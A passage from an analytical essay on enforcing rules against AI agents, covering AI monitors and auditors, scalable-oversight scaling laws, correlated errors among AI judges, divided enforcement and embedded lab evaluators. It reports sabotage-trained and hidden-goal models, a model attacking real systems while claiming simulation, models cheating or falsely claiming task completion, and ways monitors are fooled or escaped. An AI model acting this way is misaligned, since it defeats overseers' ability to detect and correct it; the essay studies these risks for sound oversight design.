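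Kolt points out that monitoring identifies problems but does not penalise them. AI could help with penalties too, by comparing a breach with past cases, proposing a sanction from a published scale and drafting the notice. In the Cournot market, an ordinary program imposed the sanctions itself, but a breach in that market was just a number above a threshold.

### Where a person still has to decide

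People are still needed to judge the evidence as a whole. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (2026), Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two harmless ones. An AI auditor produced about 2,100 test transcripts and a report on each model. A researcher who didn't know which models were which then identified all five correctly within two hours. The AI auditor's reports alone exposed only one of the three saboteurs.

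The auditor's notes on individual transcripts almost always flagged the sabotage by the other two, but it did not stand out in averages over thousands of transcripts, many of which showed milder misbehaviour. The researcher succeeded by reading the worst transcripts. The test was also fairly easy, because nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing.

Another reason to require a human decision for severe sanctions is that even an accurate monitor produces many false alarms when breaches are rare. Suppose agents take a million actions a day, of which 100 are breaches. If a monitor catches 95% of the breaches and wrongly flags 0.1% of the honest actions, it flags 95 breaches and about 1,000 honest actions, so more than nine in ten flags are wrong. An honest agent that takes 1,000 actions a day has a 63% chance of being wrongly flagged at least once each day. If every flag led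 to a sanction, obeying the rules would give an agent little protection.

An enforcer could let AI systems impose sanctions that are brief and easy to reverse, such as holding a payment for an hour, and leave decisions about heavy fines and permanent shutdown to people.

However, human reviewers have biases too. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave 192 people difficult questions that GPT-4 answered correctly 75% of the time, and told them that the model was usually right. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. Reading both sides helped when the model was wrong but gave no overall advantage. In a second study, people who researched the model's answers online became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong. Recchia and colleagues also re-examined an earlier, more encouraging experiment and concluded that people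 had probably done well partly because they knew things the models didn't, an advantage that shrinks as models improve.

### Rating an overseer

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) measures how an overseer's chances of success change as the capability gap between it and the system it oversees grows. Scalable oversight means supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. The paper models this as a game between a Guard, who tries to prevent a bad outcome, and a Houdini, who tries to bring it about and is usually more capable.

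They had language models play both roles against one another and recorded how often each Guard beat each Houdini. From these results they gave every model two Elo scores, one for each role. Elo is a rating system from chess in which only the difference between two scores matters. If the Guard's score is E_G and the Houdini's is E_H, the Guard wins with probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}}$$

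With equal scores, each side wins half the time. If the Guard is 400 points behind, its chance of winning is 1/(1 + 10), or about 9%. At 800 points behind, it is about 1%. This formula is the ratio form of the contest success function in different units. With m = 1, every 400 points multiplies a side's strength by ten, so a fourfold lead in strength equals about 240 points.

The model then links skill at a particular game to general capability, which the researchers measured with scores from Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on people's votes between models' answers. Let g be a model's general score. Its score in the game is

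$$E_d(g) = \begin{cases} E_{\text{low}} & g \le g_1 \\ E_{\text{low}} + \alpha\,(g - g_1) & g_1 < g < g_2 \\ E_{\text{high}} & g \ge g_2 \end{cases}$$

Below g₁, the model is too weak to play properly, and small improvements don't help. Between g₁ and g₂, each extra point of general capability adds α points in the game. Above g₂, the model already plays as well as anyone can. For example, a border guard who can't read won't spot a forged passport however alert he is, and a guard who already spots every forgery won't do better by becoming cleverer.

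Engels and colleagues first tried this on a counting game. Players take turns adding between 1 and 4 to a running total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. Models wrote programs to play the game. The scores roughly followed the predicted curve, levelling off once models had found the winning strategy.

The upper plateau matters for enforcement because a check that leaves no room for cleverness, such as the weighbridge, puts the agent on it.

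The researchers then used four games that resemble oversight more closely:

- In Debate, two models argue for opposite answers to a question, and a judge, who is the Guard, picks one.
- In Mafia, five villagers try to work out which player is secretly eliminating them.
- In Backdoor Code, the Houdini hides a flaw in a program and the Guard looks for it.
- In Wargames, an AI at a fictional company tries to escape from its monitor, and another model narrates what happens.

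The effect of capability differed between games. In Debate, more capable judges did better on the main set of questions, but more capable debaters gained almost nothing. In Wargames, capability helped the Guard and barely helped the Houdini. In Mafia, it helped both sides, but it helped the villagers more. Backdoor Code was the only game in which the Houdini gained more. This was mainly because stronger models more often produced a flaw that worked, though their working flaws were no better at fooling the Guard.

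So better models don't always favour the side that breaks the rules. But a Guard that gains more than its opponent from each improvement can still start so far behind that it usually loses, as it did in Mafia and Wargames.

### Chains of overseers

Nested oversight tries to close a large gap in stages. A trusted system checks a somewhat stronger one. If the stronger system passes, it becomes trusted and checks the next, and so on up to the most capable system. In the model, the chain succeeds only if every check succeeds, so its chance of success is the product of the chances at each step.

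Smaller steps make each check easier, but each extra step is another chance to fail. The simplest case shows when the first effect outweighs the second. Suppose that one point of general capability adds one point in the game for both sides. Let Δ be the general gap between the first Guard and the final Houdini, and let c be the Guard's edge, meaning how far ahead it would be in the game against a Houdini of equal general capability. With n equal steps, the chance that the whole chain succeeds is

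$$P(n) = \left[\frac{1}{1 + 10^{(\Delta/n \,-\, c)/400}}\right]^n$$

| General gap (Δ) | Guard's edge (c) | 1 step | 2 steps | 4 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0 | 9% | 6% | 2% |
| 400 | 400 | 50% | 58% | 52% |
| 800 | 800 | 50% | 83% | 88% |

With no edge, halving the gap raises the chance of success at each check from 9% to 24%, but the chance of succeeding twice in a row is only 6%. With an edge of 800 points, each check is so reliable that a chain of four is much safer than one big step. Nesting therefore helps only when the Guard already has an edge.

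Engels and colleagues applied the same reasoning to their four games, choosing the best number of steps for each. These are the results when the final Houdini is 400 points ahead of the first Guard in general capability:

| Game | Chance that oversight succeeds |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

The figure for Debate is less impressive than it looks, because a judge choosing answers at random would be right half the time. In the other three games, random play almost never wins, but oversight still fails about nine times in ten. The chances of successful oversight fall further as the gap widens. The best number of steps rises with the gap in every game except Backdoor Code, where two steps are best for moderate gaps and one is best for larger gaps.

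A chain also has to succeed with each new generation of models. Suppose it has a 90% chance of working with each generation, a new generation arrives every four months, and any failure is permanent. The chance that it has never failed falls to 50% after about 26 months.

### What the model assumes

The percentages depend on several simplifications. The researchers told models to act deceptively instead of studying models that deceive unprompted. Pretending to escape in a story is also very different from escaping. Chatbot Arena scores partly reflect which answers people like, and the estimates for gaps beyond those tested assume that skill keeps rising in a straight line. The comparison between games is probably more reliable than any single percentage.

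The assumption that the steps are independent has drawn the most direct criticism. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, UK AI Security Institute, 2026) considers a similar chain, in which each generation of AI helps produce the evidence that the next is safe. The paper raises the concern that this evidence shares methods and assumptions and comes from similarly trained systems, so the same mistake can pass through every step. Multiplying the chances at each step doesn't account for this, since five checks that share a blind spot may be little better than one.

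Other research supports this pattern. *The Oversight Game* (2025) cites a 2024 study in which weak models could judge strong ones under some conditions but failed when the capability gap became too large. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) aims for formal guarantees instead of measured odds. It uses conformal methods, which set a system's thresholds from past cases so that errors stay below a chosen rate. These guarantees usually depend on new cases resembling past ones, and an agent looking for loopholes has reason to create cases that differ.

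### The enforcer's advantages

Engels and colleagues had each Guard play the game as given. Real enforcers can often choose the game, and Engels and colleagues recommend one in which the Guard starts ahead and gains more from extra capability than the Houdini does. One way to do this is to require the agent to supply evidence before it acts, as in the catalyst example.

An enforcer with access to the agent can also restart it repeatedly from any recorded moment and change the circumstances, which is impossible with a human suspect. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos 5, which had attacked real systems while repeatedly claiming to be in a simulation. When investigators made it clearer that the systems were real, the model mostly carried on, and it stopped only once the evidence was unambiguous. This cast doubt on the simulation claim as an explanation for the attacks.

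With more computing power, an enforcer can also investigate the same agent many times. In 2025, Anthropic's AI investigator found a model's hidden goal in 13% of attempts, and it often failed because it fixated on an early guess. When many investigators worked in parallel and another system combined their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. Repeated trials also show how good the auditor is. Human auditors can't repeat a test once they know the answer, but each copy of an AI auditor can start without knowing it.

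Running more copies of an AI investigator helps less when they all look in the same places. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring a particular country, and trained them not to confess. An investigator based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a fairly small model, could chat with each one and then make ten guesses. It succeeded, meaning at least one guess was right, in 35.5% of attempts. It succeeded in 60 of 64 attempts when the hidden behaviour was concern for animal welfare, but in only 17 of 64 when it was a tendency to defer to users. When the investigator could also read transcripts from a second auditing program, its successes rose to 41 for deference but fell to 37 for animal welfare.

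The best tool raised success to 58.0% without looking inside the target model, by using another model to write varied openings for the target to continue. Tools that examine a model's internal workings did worse and helped mainly with the easier targets. Some of them revealed useful clues that the investigator ignored or misread. In Anthropic's 2025 test, by contrast, examining the model's internals and searching its training data were essential to success. Privileged access is clearly worth having, but its value depends on how the auditor uses it and how the model acquired the behaviour.

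All these auditors were looking for behaviours that researchers had planted. Real problems may be harder to recognise. Anthropic's testing before release did not show how badly its models would behave in the 2026 incidents. The company had never tried a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no permitted solution. An enforcer can repeat a test as often as it likes only after someone has thought of that test.

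### When overseers make the same mistakes

Using many checks helps most when they fail independently. Suppose two monitors each miss 10% of breaches. If their misses are unrelated, they both miss only 1% of breaches. If the correlation between their errors is 0.56, they both miss about 6%. An agent that learns which breaches fall in that 6% can limit itself to those, so the average detection rate no longer deters it.

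The figure of 0.56 comes from Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, who had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two answers. Each model was right 91% to 93% of the time, but all three made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as chance would predict. To show how much independent evidence a panel provides, Hossain and colleagues use the formula

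$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n - 1)\bar{\rho}}$$

where n is the number of judges and ρ̄ is the average correlation between their errors. For these three judges, it gives 3/(1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4. A panel of ten weaker judges with a correlation of 0.21 was worth about 3.5. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine judges provided about two judges' worth of evidence, and that the best single judge did better than the panel.

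Correlated judges can still be accurate. A majority vote of the three leading models was right 93.3% of the time, more often than any other panel in the test. But on a second dataset, about safety, the three models averaged 71% accuracy and their majority vote only 68%, because the other two outvoted the best judge.

Buying monitors from different companies may not solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer shared more errors, but so did accurate models in general. Among the leading models that Hossain and colleagues tested, errors were about as correlated between companies as within one. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between two different kinds of AI judge.

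### Leniency towards similar models

Overseers can also be biased towards agents that resemble them. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, had nine AI judges mark other models' written answers to exam questions without an answer key. They compared the marks with each model's accuracy on multiple-choice versions of the same questions. They also measured how similar each model was to its judge, based on how much more often the two agreed, including on wrong answers, than their accuracy alone would explain.

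One of the nine judges, a large Qwen model, marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a large Llama model's. On the multiple-choice questions, the small Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%, so the judge had ranked them in the wrong order. All nine judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. Models from different families could also be similar.

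If this carries over to breaches of rules, an agent built on a model like the overseer's would be less likely to get caught, which would give operators a reason to choose such agents. An agent built on a different kind of model might face more suspicion for the same conduct, and so be wrongly sanctioned more often. The judges in this study marked exam answers, and some were quite small models, so the size of the effect in enforcement is unknown. But Goel and colleagues also found that as models became more capable, their mistakes became more alike, which suggests that the problem won't disappear by itself.

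A persuasive explanation can mislead an overseer. In Anthropic's tests, an AI monitor that read an agent's reasoning sometimes accepted the agent's mistaken account of the situation.

### Relying on the overseer's own alignment

If an AI system detects the breaches, sanctions still depend on alignment. They work only if that system does its job faithfully, and its developers rely on training to make sure that it does. But Pierucci and colleagues turned to sanctions as an alternative because they doubted that training could reliably give capable agents the right values.

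The compliance condition determines how faithful the overseer must be. In the original example, an agent that broke the rule gained 100 and lost 120 on average. If the overseer reports only a fraction f of the breaches it detects, the expected loss is 120 × f, so f must be at least 0.83 for the agent to comply. An overseer that hides one in five reduces the expected loss to 96, which is less than the gain, so the agent disobeys. If the agent can predict which breaches the overseer will ignore, even a much higher f won't deter it from committing those.

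An AI overseer seems to need much less alignment than an agent does when the breaches it looks for are simple and frequent. The detector in the Cournot market, for example, needed no values at all. An overseer has a narrow job and can work without money, internet access or long-term plans, so a flaw in its values can do less harm. Developers can also measure its error rate before they rely on it. But its judgment matters more when it has to decide whether a customer was misled or a research result is honest, and no simple program can check all of those decisions.

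Recent AI-assisted safety research gives some reason for optimism. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) describes AI systems that train other models to correct known faults, such as deception. According to Anthropic, Claude found fixes for all ten faults it was given. On deception, the automated researchers closed 85% of the gap in safety scores, while human researchers closed 20%. The fixes also worked on tests that Claude hadn't seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes using Claude to study how to supervise stronger models. Anthropic reports that its AI agents outperformed human researchers at training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision.

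AI researchers do best on problems like these, which have a score to improve. Cheating can also produce a high score, and a monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 runs in the first project for possible cheating. None of the confirmed attempts was among the reported methods, but the monitor checked runs only after they had finished.

Bowkis and colleagues worry more about questions whose answers can't be scored reliably, such as whether a collection of test results shows that a new model is safe. They expect training on human approval to remove the errors that reviewers notice and leave the ones they miss. They also cite developers' tests with impossible programming tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished 29% of the time. An AI investigator could face a similarly impossible task if an enforcer asked it to find the culprit in a case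 where nobody had broken a rule.

An enforcer can protect agents from false accusations by requiring the overseer to point to the exact action and the rule it broke. Someone else can then check the claim, much as the researcher in the sabotage test read the worst transcripts. An overseer that reports nothing is much harder to check, because someone would have to search all the records again.

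## Dividing enforcement among several bodies

An overseer that stays silent about a breach is easier to catch if another body watches the same conduct. Other bodies can share enforcement in two different ways. Separation of powers gives each body a single function, such as detecting breaches or judging them, so that none can punish anyone alone. This mainly protects people from an enforcer that abuses its power. Polycentric governance gives several bodies overlapping authority, mainly to protect people when an enforcer fails to act, since another body can then step in.

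### One function each, or overlapping authority

In *The Spirit of the Laws* (1748), Montesquieu argued for separating the powers to make laws, carry them out and judge disputes, because anyone who held all three could write oppressive laws and then enforce them oppressively. In *Federalist 51* (1788), an essay defending the proposed US Constitution, James Madison argued that keeping these powers apart once a constitution had divided them required giving each official the means and a personal motive to resist the others: "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition." He also wanted the members of each branch to depend as little as possible on the other branches for their pay.

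Enforcement against AI agents could be divided so that a regulator writes the rule on payments, a software company runs the monitor, a tribunal judges the evidence and a bank freezes the account. Someone who takes control of the monitor can hide breaches or invent them, but can't freeze an account without deceiving the tribunal. The drawback is that someone who takes control of just the monitor, the tribunal or the bank can block a justified sanction.

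The political scientist Vincent Ostrom, with Charles Tiebout and Robert Warren, used the word "polycentric" in 1961 for metropolitan areas where many governments made decisions independently. Many reformers thought this overlap wasteful and wanted to merge the governments. The three replied that the arrangement could work well if the governments competed, made contracts with one another and had a way to settle disputes.

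### What Elinor Ostrom found in the field

Elinor Ostrom tested this claim on police forces. In 1970 her team compared three small towns near Indianapolis, each with its own force, with similar neighbourhoods served by the much larger city force. Residents of the towns reported being victims of fewer crimes and receiving better service. Later studies of other metropolitan areas found that small forces did well at patrol, but that it made sense to share crime laboratories over a wider area. In her 2009 Nobel lecture, Ostrom said these studies had found no large, centralised force that did better on several measures than smaller forces serving similar neighbourhoods.

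The police studies show that many enforcers can do at least as well as one, but they don't show that enforcers catch each other's failures. The irrigation systems in Elinor Ostrom's *Governing the Commons* (1990) are closer to overlapping enforcement. Around Valencia in Spain, under arrangements that lasted for centuries, farmers took turns drawing water from a canal. The farmer next in line had a strong reason to watch the one taking water, hired guards patrolled the canals, and a weekly water court heard disputes. A farmer who took water out of turn therefore had to escape the notice of both neighbours and guards.

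*Local Enforcement and Better Forests* (Gibson, Williams and Ostrom, 2005) covered 178 groups of forest users. Forests were in better condition where users monitored them regularly, even after allowing for how organised the group was, how much it depended on the forest and how well its members trusted each other. This is a correlation, and people may also watch a forest more closely because it is still worth protecting.

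Ostrom found that enforcement of this kind lasted when it was clear who had the right to use the resource, the users could change the rules, the monitors answered to the users, sanctions started small, and outside governments didn't overrule the arrangement. Few of these conditions hold for AI agents. A Valencian farmer could see the water in his neighbour's field and expected to live beside that neighbour for decades, whereas an agent may work for ten minutes under an account that nobody recognises. A few cloud companies with long-standing customers and shared records would come closer to meeting Ostrom's conditions.

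### Why two regulators can cost more to corrupt

*Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* (Laffont and Martimort, 1999) examines dividing information among regulators. A firm knows something about itself that the government doesn't, and the government relies on regulators who may discover it but would accept a bribe to hide it. To keep a regulator honest, the government has to pay at least as much for a report as the firm would pay for silence.

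A simplified example shows why splitting the information can lower that price. Suppose a firm has two facts to hide. It gains 100 if both stay secret, 20 if only one does, and nothing if neither does. A single regulator who has found both can charge up to 100 for silence, so the government must offer a reward of 100.

Now suppose a different regulator finds each fact, and neither knows what the other will do. If the second regulator stays silent, the first one's silence is worth 80 to the firm, because it raises the firm's gain from 20 to 100. If the second regulator reports, the first one's silence is worth only 20. A regulator who wants to be sure the firm will accept can therefore ask for no more than 20. The government now needs two rewards of 20, or 40 in total, instead of one of 100.

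The result depends on regulators avoiding offers that the firm might refuse. They have some reason to avoid them, since a firm that refuses to pay a bribe can be a witness against the regulator who asked. But a regulator willing to take that risk could ask for 80, and would do better on average if the chance that the other stayed silent was above a quarter. Laffont and Martimort find that their result holds under different preferences for the firm and a different order of moves, as long as regulators make only offers the firm is sure to accept. The result would also fail if the regulators shared what they knew and bargained together, because they could again ask for 100. Two AI monitors that share a memory, or that an attacker can reach through one account, are in much the same position as regulators who bargain together.

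Dividing enforcement has drawbacks even when it works. Using a related model, *Renegotiation design with multiple regulators* (Martimort, 1999) found that dividing regulation reduced both the firm's profit from its private information and allocative efficiency, meaning how closely production matches what people value. Division can also make fraud harder for investigators to spot, because two small transfers that look innocent in separate records may be obvious fraud in a combined one.

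A government can also involve outsiders without giving them power to decide. *The Politics of Government Decision Making* (Laffont and Tirole, 1988) analyses public hearings in which advocacy groups can challenge a proposal from a regulator who may side with the industry. For AI agents, this would mean letting customers or rival firms see the evidence before an enforcer closes a case.

### The arithmetic of five enforcers

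Suppose there are five enforcers, and each has a 0.2 chance of capture, independently of the others. Capture can lead to misuse, in which captured enforcers punish someone who broke no rule, or to blockage, in which they refuse to punish someone who did. The risk of each depends on how many enforcers must agree before a sanction goes ahead. If the number is k, the chance that enough of them are captured for misuse is

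$$P_{\text{misuse}} = \sum_{i=k}^{5} \binom{5}{i}\, 0.2^{\,i}\; 0.8^{\,5-i}$$

Blockage requires the capture of at least 6 − k enforcers, since fewer than k honest ones then remain.

| Enforcers who must agree | Chance of misuse | Chance of blockage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (any one may act) | 67.2% | 0.03% |
| 2 | 26.3% | 0.7% |
| 3 (majority) | 5.8% | 5.8% |
| 4 | 0.7% | 26.3% |
| 5 (all must agree) | 0.03% | 67.2% |

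The top row is pure polycentric governance, and the bottom row is close to separation of powers, where every body has to do its part. Each risk would be 20% with a single enforcer, so a majority of five lowers both.

The number of enforcers who must agree can depend on the sanction. For example, any one of the five could hold a payment for an hour, while permanently deleting an agent could require four. This would make it hard for an agent to prevent a first response and for an attacker to use the enforcers to destroy an innocent agent.

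These figures assume that captures are independent. Suppose there is also a 0.1 chance of a flaw that captures all five at once, such as a weakness in software they all use. Under majority rule, each risk becomes

$$0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.058 \approx 0.152$$

or 15.2%. Adding four more enforcers with the same flaw lowers this only to 11.8%, and no number of them can bring it below 10%. Halving the chance of the shared flaw lowers it to 10.5% with the original five. Independence therefore matters more than number.

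Dividing enforcement also doesn't help if each enforcer is too weak on its own. If agents improve until each enforcer has a 60% chance of being captured, a majority of five will be captured 68% of the time, which is worse than relying on one enforcer. Requiring a majority increases the advantage of whichever side is already stronger, much as a decisive contest does.

The resources needed for an attack follow the same pattern. In the earlier example, an agent stood to gain 100 from a breach and could disable the only monitor by spending 30. With five monitors that each take 30 to disable, it must spend 150 if any one of them can trigger the sanction, which is more than it would gain. Under majority rule, it must disable three, which takes 90 and leaves a gain of 10. If all five must agree, it needs to disable only one. But if the monitors run the same program and one method defeats them all,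 the agent spends 30 on that method whatever the voting rule.

### Monitors, auditors and the law

Buying AI monitors from several developers may add little independence, given the shared errors Hossain and colleagues found. It may be better to combine an AI monitor with a fixed spending limit and a person who handles customers' complaints, because an explanation that fools the AI monitor has no effect on the limit. Competition between developers could still encourage reporting, in line with Madison's idea of using ambition to counteract ambition. A company has good reason to report a rival's agent, though it also has reason to report one falsely.

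State law could require outside auditors. California's legislature passed a bill in 2024 that would have made the developers of the largest models commission yearly audits, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The state's 2025 Act requires large developers to describe how they use outside evaluators, and lets them choose the evaluators.

New York City has more experience with compulsory audits, though of simpler software. Since July 2023 it has enforced a law requiring employers that use automated hiring tools to get an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found published audits for only 18. Some of the others may not have needed one, but outsiders couldn't tell, because employers largely decide for themselves whether the law covers their software.

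The city agency responsible for the law did little better. It reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The state comptroller's auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases, according to a report published in December 2025. The auditors' overlapping authority let them find possible violations the agency had missed, but they could only recommend changes, so sanctions still depended on the agency.

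### Evaluators inside the laboratories

An auditor who sees only a finished model may arrive too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version couldn't have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo Research, a non-governmental evaluator, stands to gain from access during development, but the point about timing is sound. Since the incidents of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI have both agreed to let outside evaluators work inside their companies.

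Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive access similar to an employee's and would publish its risk assessments. The company is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic wants evaluators who hold no equity in the company they evaluate and don't depend on it for money.

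Accenture doesn't easily fit that description. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its work, and the two companies have run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the laboratories they assess. Accenture might still do honest work, but a harsh report could put a valuable partnership at risk. Anthropic has also discussed pilots with non-profits that would use their own money, which would remove this problem if they can raise enough.

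OpenAI signed up four evaluators in November, as OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* explains. The table lists their assignments and Anthropic's two best-documented ones.

| Evaluator | Laboratory | What it examines | Limit on its independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risks from its models | Anthropic controls access |
| Accenture | Anthropic | How it builds and deploys models | Anthropic pays it and is a business partner |
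| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models try to undermine human control | OpenAI chooses which staff it may talk to |
| METR | OpenAI | Alignment and monitoring in the largest reinforcement learning run | Also evaluates Anthropic |
| Transluce | OpenAI | OpenAI's own tests of its models' behaviour | The pilot lasts six weeks |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | Models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

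Some details of these assignments come from ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Having METR assess both companies makes them easier to compare, but any blind spot in its methods would affect both assessments.

Apollo's terms with OpenAI show how much an evaluator's findings can depend on the company it evaluates. Six Apollo staff will spend four months at OpenAI and can see relevant code, training results and unfinished models. But UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays a TechCrunch report, adds that the access covers only agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI may withhold information for technical, security or commercial reasons, though it has promised not to do so merely because the information is unflattering. It can also limit the evidence Apollo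 publishes to support its conclusions.

The most useful protection is probably Apollo's right to describe these limits in public, which Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls "meta-transparency". If OpenAI refuses to show it a training run's records, Apollo can report the refusal, and readers will know not to treat its silence about that run as reassurance. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) welcomes the programme but says it falls short of chief executive Sam Altman's September pledge, which Mowshowitz reads as a promise of employee-level access.

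Evaluators also need employees who are willing to talk. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called breaches of its rules on sensitive information. Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a reprint of a CNBC report, recounts that two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, and that OpenAI disputed this. Outsiders can't easily tell who is right, but one of the dismissed employees wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If so, evaluators could miss what employees know even with full access to the computers.

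An evaluator with its own money and full access may still depend on the company for tools, as METR depended on one of OpenAI's models in its Hugging Face investigation. An evaluator needs AI help to read millions of records, but it could at least have some people and a different developer's model recheck a sample.

### Four layers in the White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes as one page long. Each company promises internal controls on its models, an internal team to check the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to make sure problems are fixed.

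This resembles separation of powers in that the people who run the controls don't judge whether they work, but each company arranges all four layers for itself. The accord sets up no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. A company determined to release a model could choose a lenient auditor, restrict what the auditor sees and rely on a friendly board. In the arithmetic above, the company's management is a shared flaw that can affect every layer at once.

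The accord also lacks a sanction. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that it has no formal enforcement mechanism, and Trump called it "morally binding". According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed at a meeting on 3 December to hire their auditors by 31 December and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. They will also aim to have a board committee review their compliance by the January date. These deadlines make failure easier to see, but a company that misses one faces only embarrassment under the accord itself.

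Other bodies can impose sanctions under existing law. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has opened an investigation into possible unfair or deceptive practices at leading AI companies. A company that publicly promises audits and then evades them might give the FTC grounds for a deception case. In November, California sued OpenAI. ITPro reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", a claim no court has tested yet.

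This is closer to the Ostroms' design, because California doesn't need the White House's permission to sue. The FTC is less independent of the White House, since its chairman is also vice chair of the president's task force on AI. Both California and the FTC can still obtain documents that a company might refuse to show an evaluator, so they are a useful backstop even if neither can match the evaluators' technical skill.

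### When many hands means no one responsible

Dividing enforcement can also give each body a reason to think a problem is someone else's. In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described this among public officials as the "problem of many hands". Gardhouse and colleagues apply it to AI agents, where responsibility, control and knowledge are spread over so many parties that none sees the whole risk.

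Suppose a start-up builds an agent that screens job applicants. The agent uses a second company's model and a third company's browsing tool, and an employer runs it. Under the EU's AI Act, a national authority supervises the start-up's system and the AI Office supervises the model. If one company had made both the model and the system, the AI Office would supervise both. The maker of the browsing tool falls outside both categories, so the Act relies mainly on contracts to make that company share information. If the agent rejects applicants because the tool misread their records, the start-up may blame the tool, the toolmaker may blame the model, and the employer may not know that anything went wrong.

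The Act requires providers to report a serious incident once they can establish a causal link to their system or model. Gardhouse and colleagues observe that this link can be difficult to establish when several components cause the harm together. The evidence may be in another company's records.

Adding enforcers can reduce the chance that anyone investigates. Suppose a single responsible authority investigates 90% of suspicious cases. If three authorities share the responsibility and each independently investigates only half, because it expects the others to act or to pay for the investigation, the chance that at least one investigates is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%. The remedy is to name one body that must act first and let the others step in after a deadline. The others can then pick up cases the first body misses, but it can't use their involvement as an excuse not to act.

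Gardhouse and colleagues suggest pooling the information already collected under the Act in the AI Office or another central body. This would help someone understand the overall situation, but it seems to conflict with Laffont and Martimort's reason for splitting information, since a single regulator who knows everything can sell its silence for more. Giving complete copies to two regulators would avoid the conflict. In the earlier example, one regulator's silence would be worth nothing to the firm if the other reported both facts. However, thieves would have two complete sets of confidential records to target instead of one.

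### How Sui's validators froze stolen funds

In May 2025, the many separate operators of Sui enforced a rule together at short notice. Sui is a blockchain, a shared ledger of transactions that many computers maintain. Its operators, called validators, approve transactions, and their votes are weighted by stake, the amount of Sui's currency that they and their supporters have deposited. On 22 May, an attacker exploited an arithmetic error in Cetus, an exchange that runs on Sui, and took about $223 million.

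Validators responded by changing a configuration file so that their computers would reject transactions from the attacker's accounts. They coordinated this with the Sui Foundation, which supports the network, and held no vote, according to Blockworks' *$160M in stolen funds puts Sui’s decentralization to the test*. A transaction on Sui needs approval from validators with about two-thirds of the stake, so those with just over a third can freeze an account by refusing its transactions. The validators froze about $160 million. Wublock's *How Did Sui Freeze $160M from a Hacker?* explains that another $60 million had already left for other blockchains, where Sui's validators had no power. An agent that can move its money or its own copies to another network could escape enforcement the same way.

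Returning the money required more power than freezing it. Mysten Labs, the company that first developed Sui, proposed software that would let a chosen transaction go through without the usual signature check, but withdrew the proposal within hours, after objections. Cetus then asked for a vote on a narrower change, which would let a specified address make one fixed transaction on behalf of each of the attacker's two accounts. Voting ran from 27 to 29 May. Sui Foundation reported that validators with 90.9% of the stake had voted yes, and that it had excluded its own stake from the count.

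The recovered money went into an account with six keys, any four of which could release it. Cetus, the Sui Foundation and a security company called OtterSec held two each. Cetus was to propose payments, OtterSec was to check them against the published plan, and the Foundation was to sign only if another key holder couldn't. This arrangement separates proposing payments from checking them and provides a backup in case one party fails.

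However, only three organisations held the six keys, two each. If each key had a separate 0.2 chance of capture, the chance of losing at least four would be 1.7%. But capturing any two organisations yields four keys, so if each organisation has a 0.2 chance of capture, the risk is 10.4%. Even that figure assumes the organisations are independent, but the Foundation was also lending money to Cetus as part of the recovery plan.

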